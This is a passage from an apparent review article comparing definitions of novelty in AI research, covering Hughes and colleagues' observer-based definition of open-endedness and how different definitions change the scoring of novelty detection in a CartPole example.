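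The theory also separates new examples from a new reality. A song the customer has not yet named is like the rare gust, because it always belonged to the genre but is new to the assistant. A customer with a different genre in mind is like a transformed environment. The theory assumes the customer never changes her mind, so it doesn't cover a rule change in the middle of a game.

Its definition of novelty is also very strict, because anything short of an exact match counts as novel. In CartPole, almost every set of readings would be novel. Espírito Santo and colleagues themselves call the definition "reductionist".

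### Novelty for an observer

In research on open-ended systems, which are systems that keep producing new things, the relevant agent may be an onlooker. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define novelty for an observer who watches a series of artefacts and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error about artefact *T* after studying the first *t* artefacts. The series is novel if

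for every *t* and every later *T*, there is some *T*′ after *T* with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*)

The series is novel if an observer who stops learning at any point will always meet something harder to predict later. It is learnable if studying more of it always reduces the prediction error, so that ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable.

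The paper illustrates the definition with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could not learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them novel and learnable. A superintelligent alien could understand the designs but might find nothing new in them. The system is therefore open-ended for the student but not for the mouse or the alien.

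Learnability excludes some series that would otherwise count as open-ended. If someone keeps switching a noisy television to channels with arbitrary new distributions, each channel may be novel, but earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one, so the series is not learnable.

The definition applies to whole series, not single events, so it cannot classify the changes in the table of test cases. If gravity in CartPole rises once and then stays constant, an observer who learned only from the old world will make larger errors after the rise, but those errors will not keep growing. The series is therefore not novel under this definition, although the rise is novel under most of the others.

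*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) emphasises that the observer's predictive state must stay fixed while one judges later artefacts. The unified framework similarly stops the agent's record before a change begins.

The observer's judgments are relative but not arbitrary, because Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose the measure of error in advance, without knowledge of the system. An observer who could choose it afterwards might ignore the system's output and find novelty in artefacts the observer had created. Once the observer and the measure are fixed, anyone with the same information can calculate the result. The same is true of a test of novelty once its reference agent is fixed, so every laboratory can get the same answer from a relative definition.

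### Two questions under one word

The environment-based and agent-relative views mostly answer different questions. The first concerns what changed, and the second concerns for whom the change is new, or whose knowledge or plans it defeats. Molineaux and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that both lines of research use the word "novelty" for "historical and language reasons". Eric Kildebeck co-wrote their paper and also the Tufts paper that calls novelty intrinsically agent-relative. He may have gone along with his co-authors' wording in one of them, but it is also consistent to use both definitions for different purposes.

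The environment-based view provides the exact description of a change that a laboratory needs to repeat an experiment. To interpret the resulting score, the laboratory also needs to know what the agent had already encountered, what it knew and what it relied on. Without that history, a success under stronger gravity could mean either that the agent adapted or that it had already trained under stronger gravity.

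Separating the questions leaves one disagreement unresolved. Boult and colleagues object that any set of transformations is incomplete. This concerns which changes can occur, not whom they are new to, so researchers who agreed on how to use the word "novelty" could still disagree about it.

In practice, the choice of definition matters most for scoring detection. Suppose the CartPole agent raises an alarm at the first gust it encounters and stays silent when its own push becomes stronger. If novelty means a change to the environment, the alarm was false and the silence was a miss. If novelty means something absent from the agent's history, the alarm was correct and the silence was still a miss. If only changes that break the agent's strategy count, the alarm was false and the silence was correct.

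Scores for accommodation depend less on the definition of novelty. The definition can still affect which trials a tester includes, as the example with ten values of gravity shows, but it does not affect whether the pole stayed up in a given trial.
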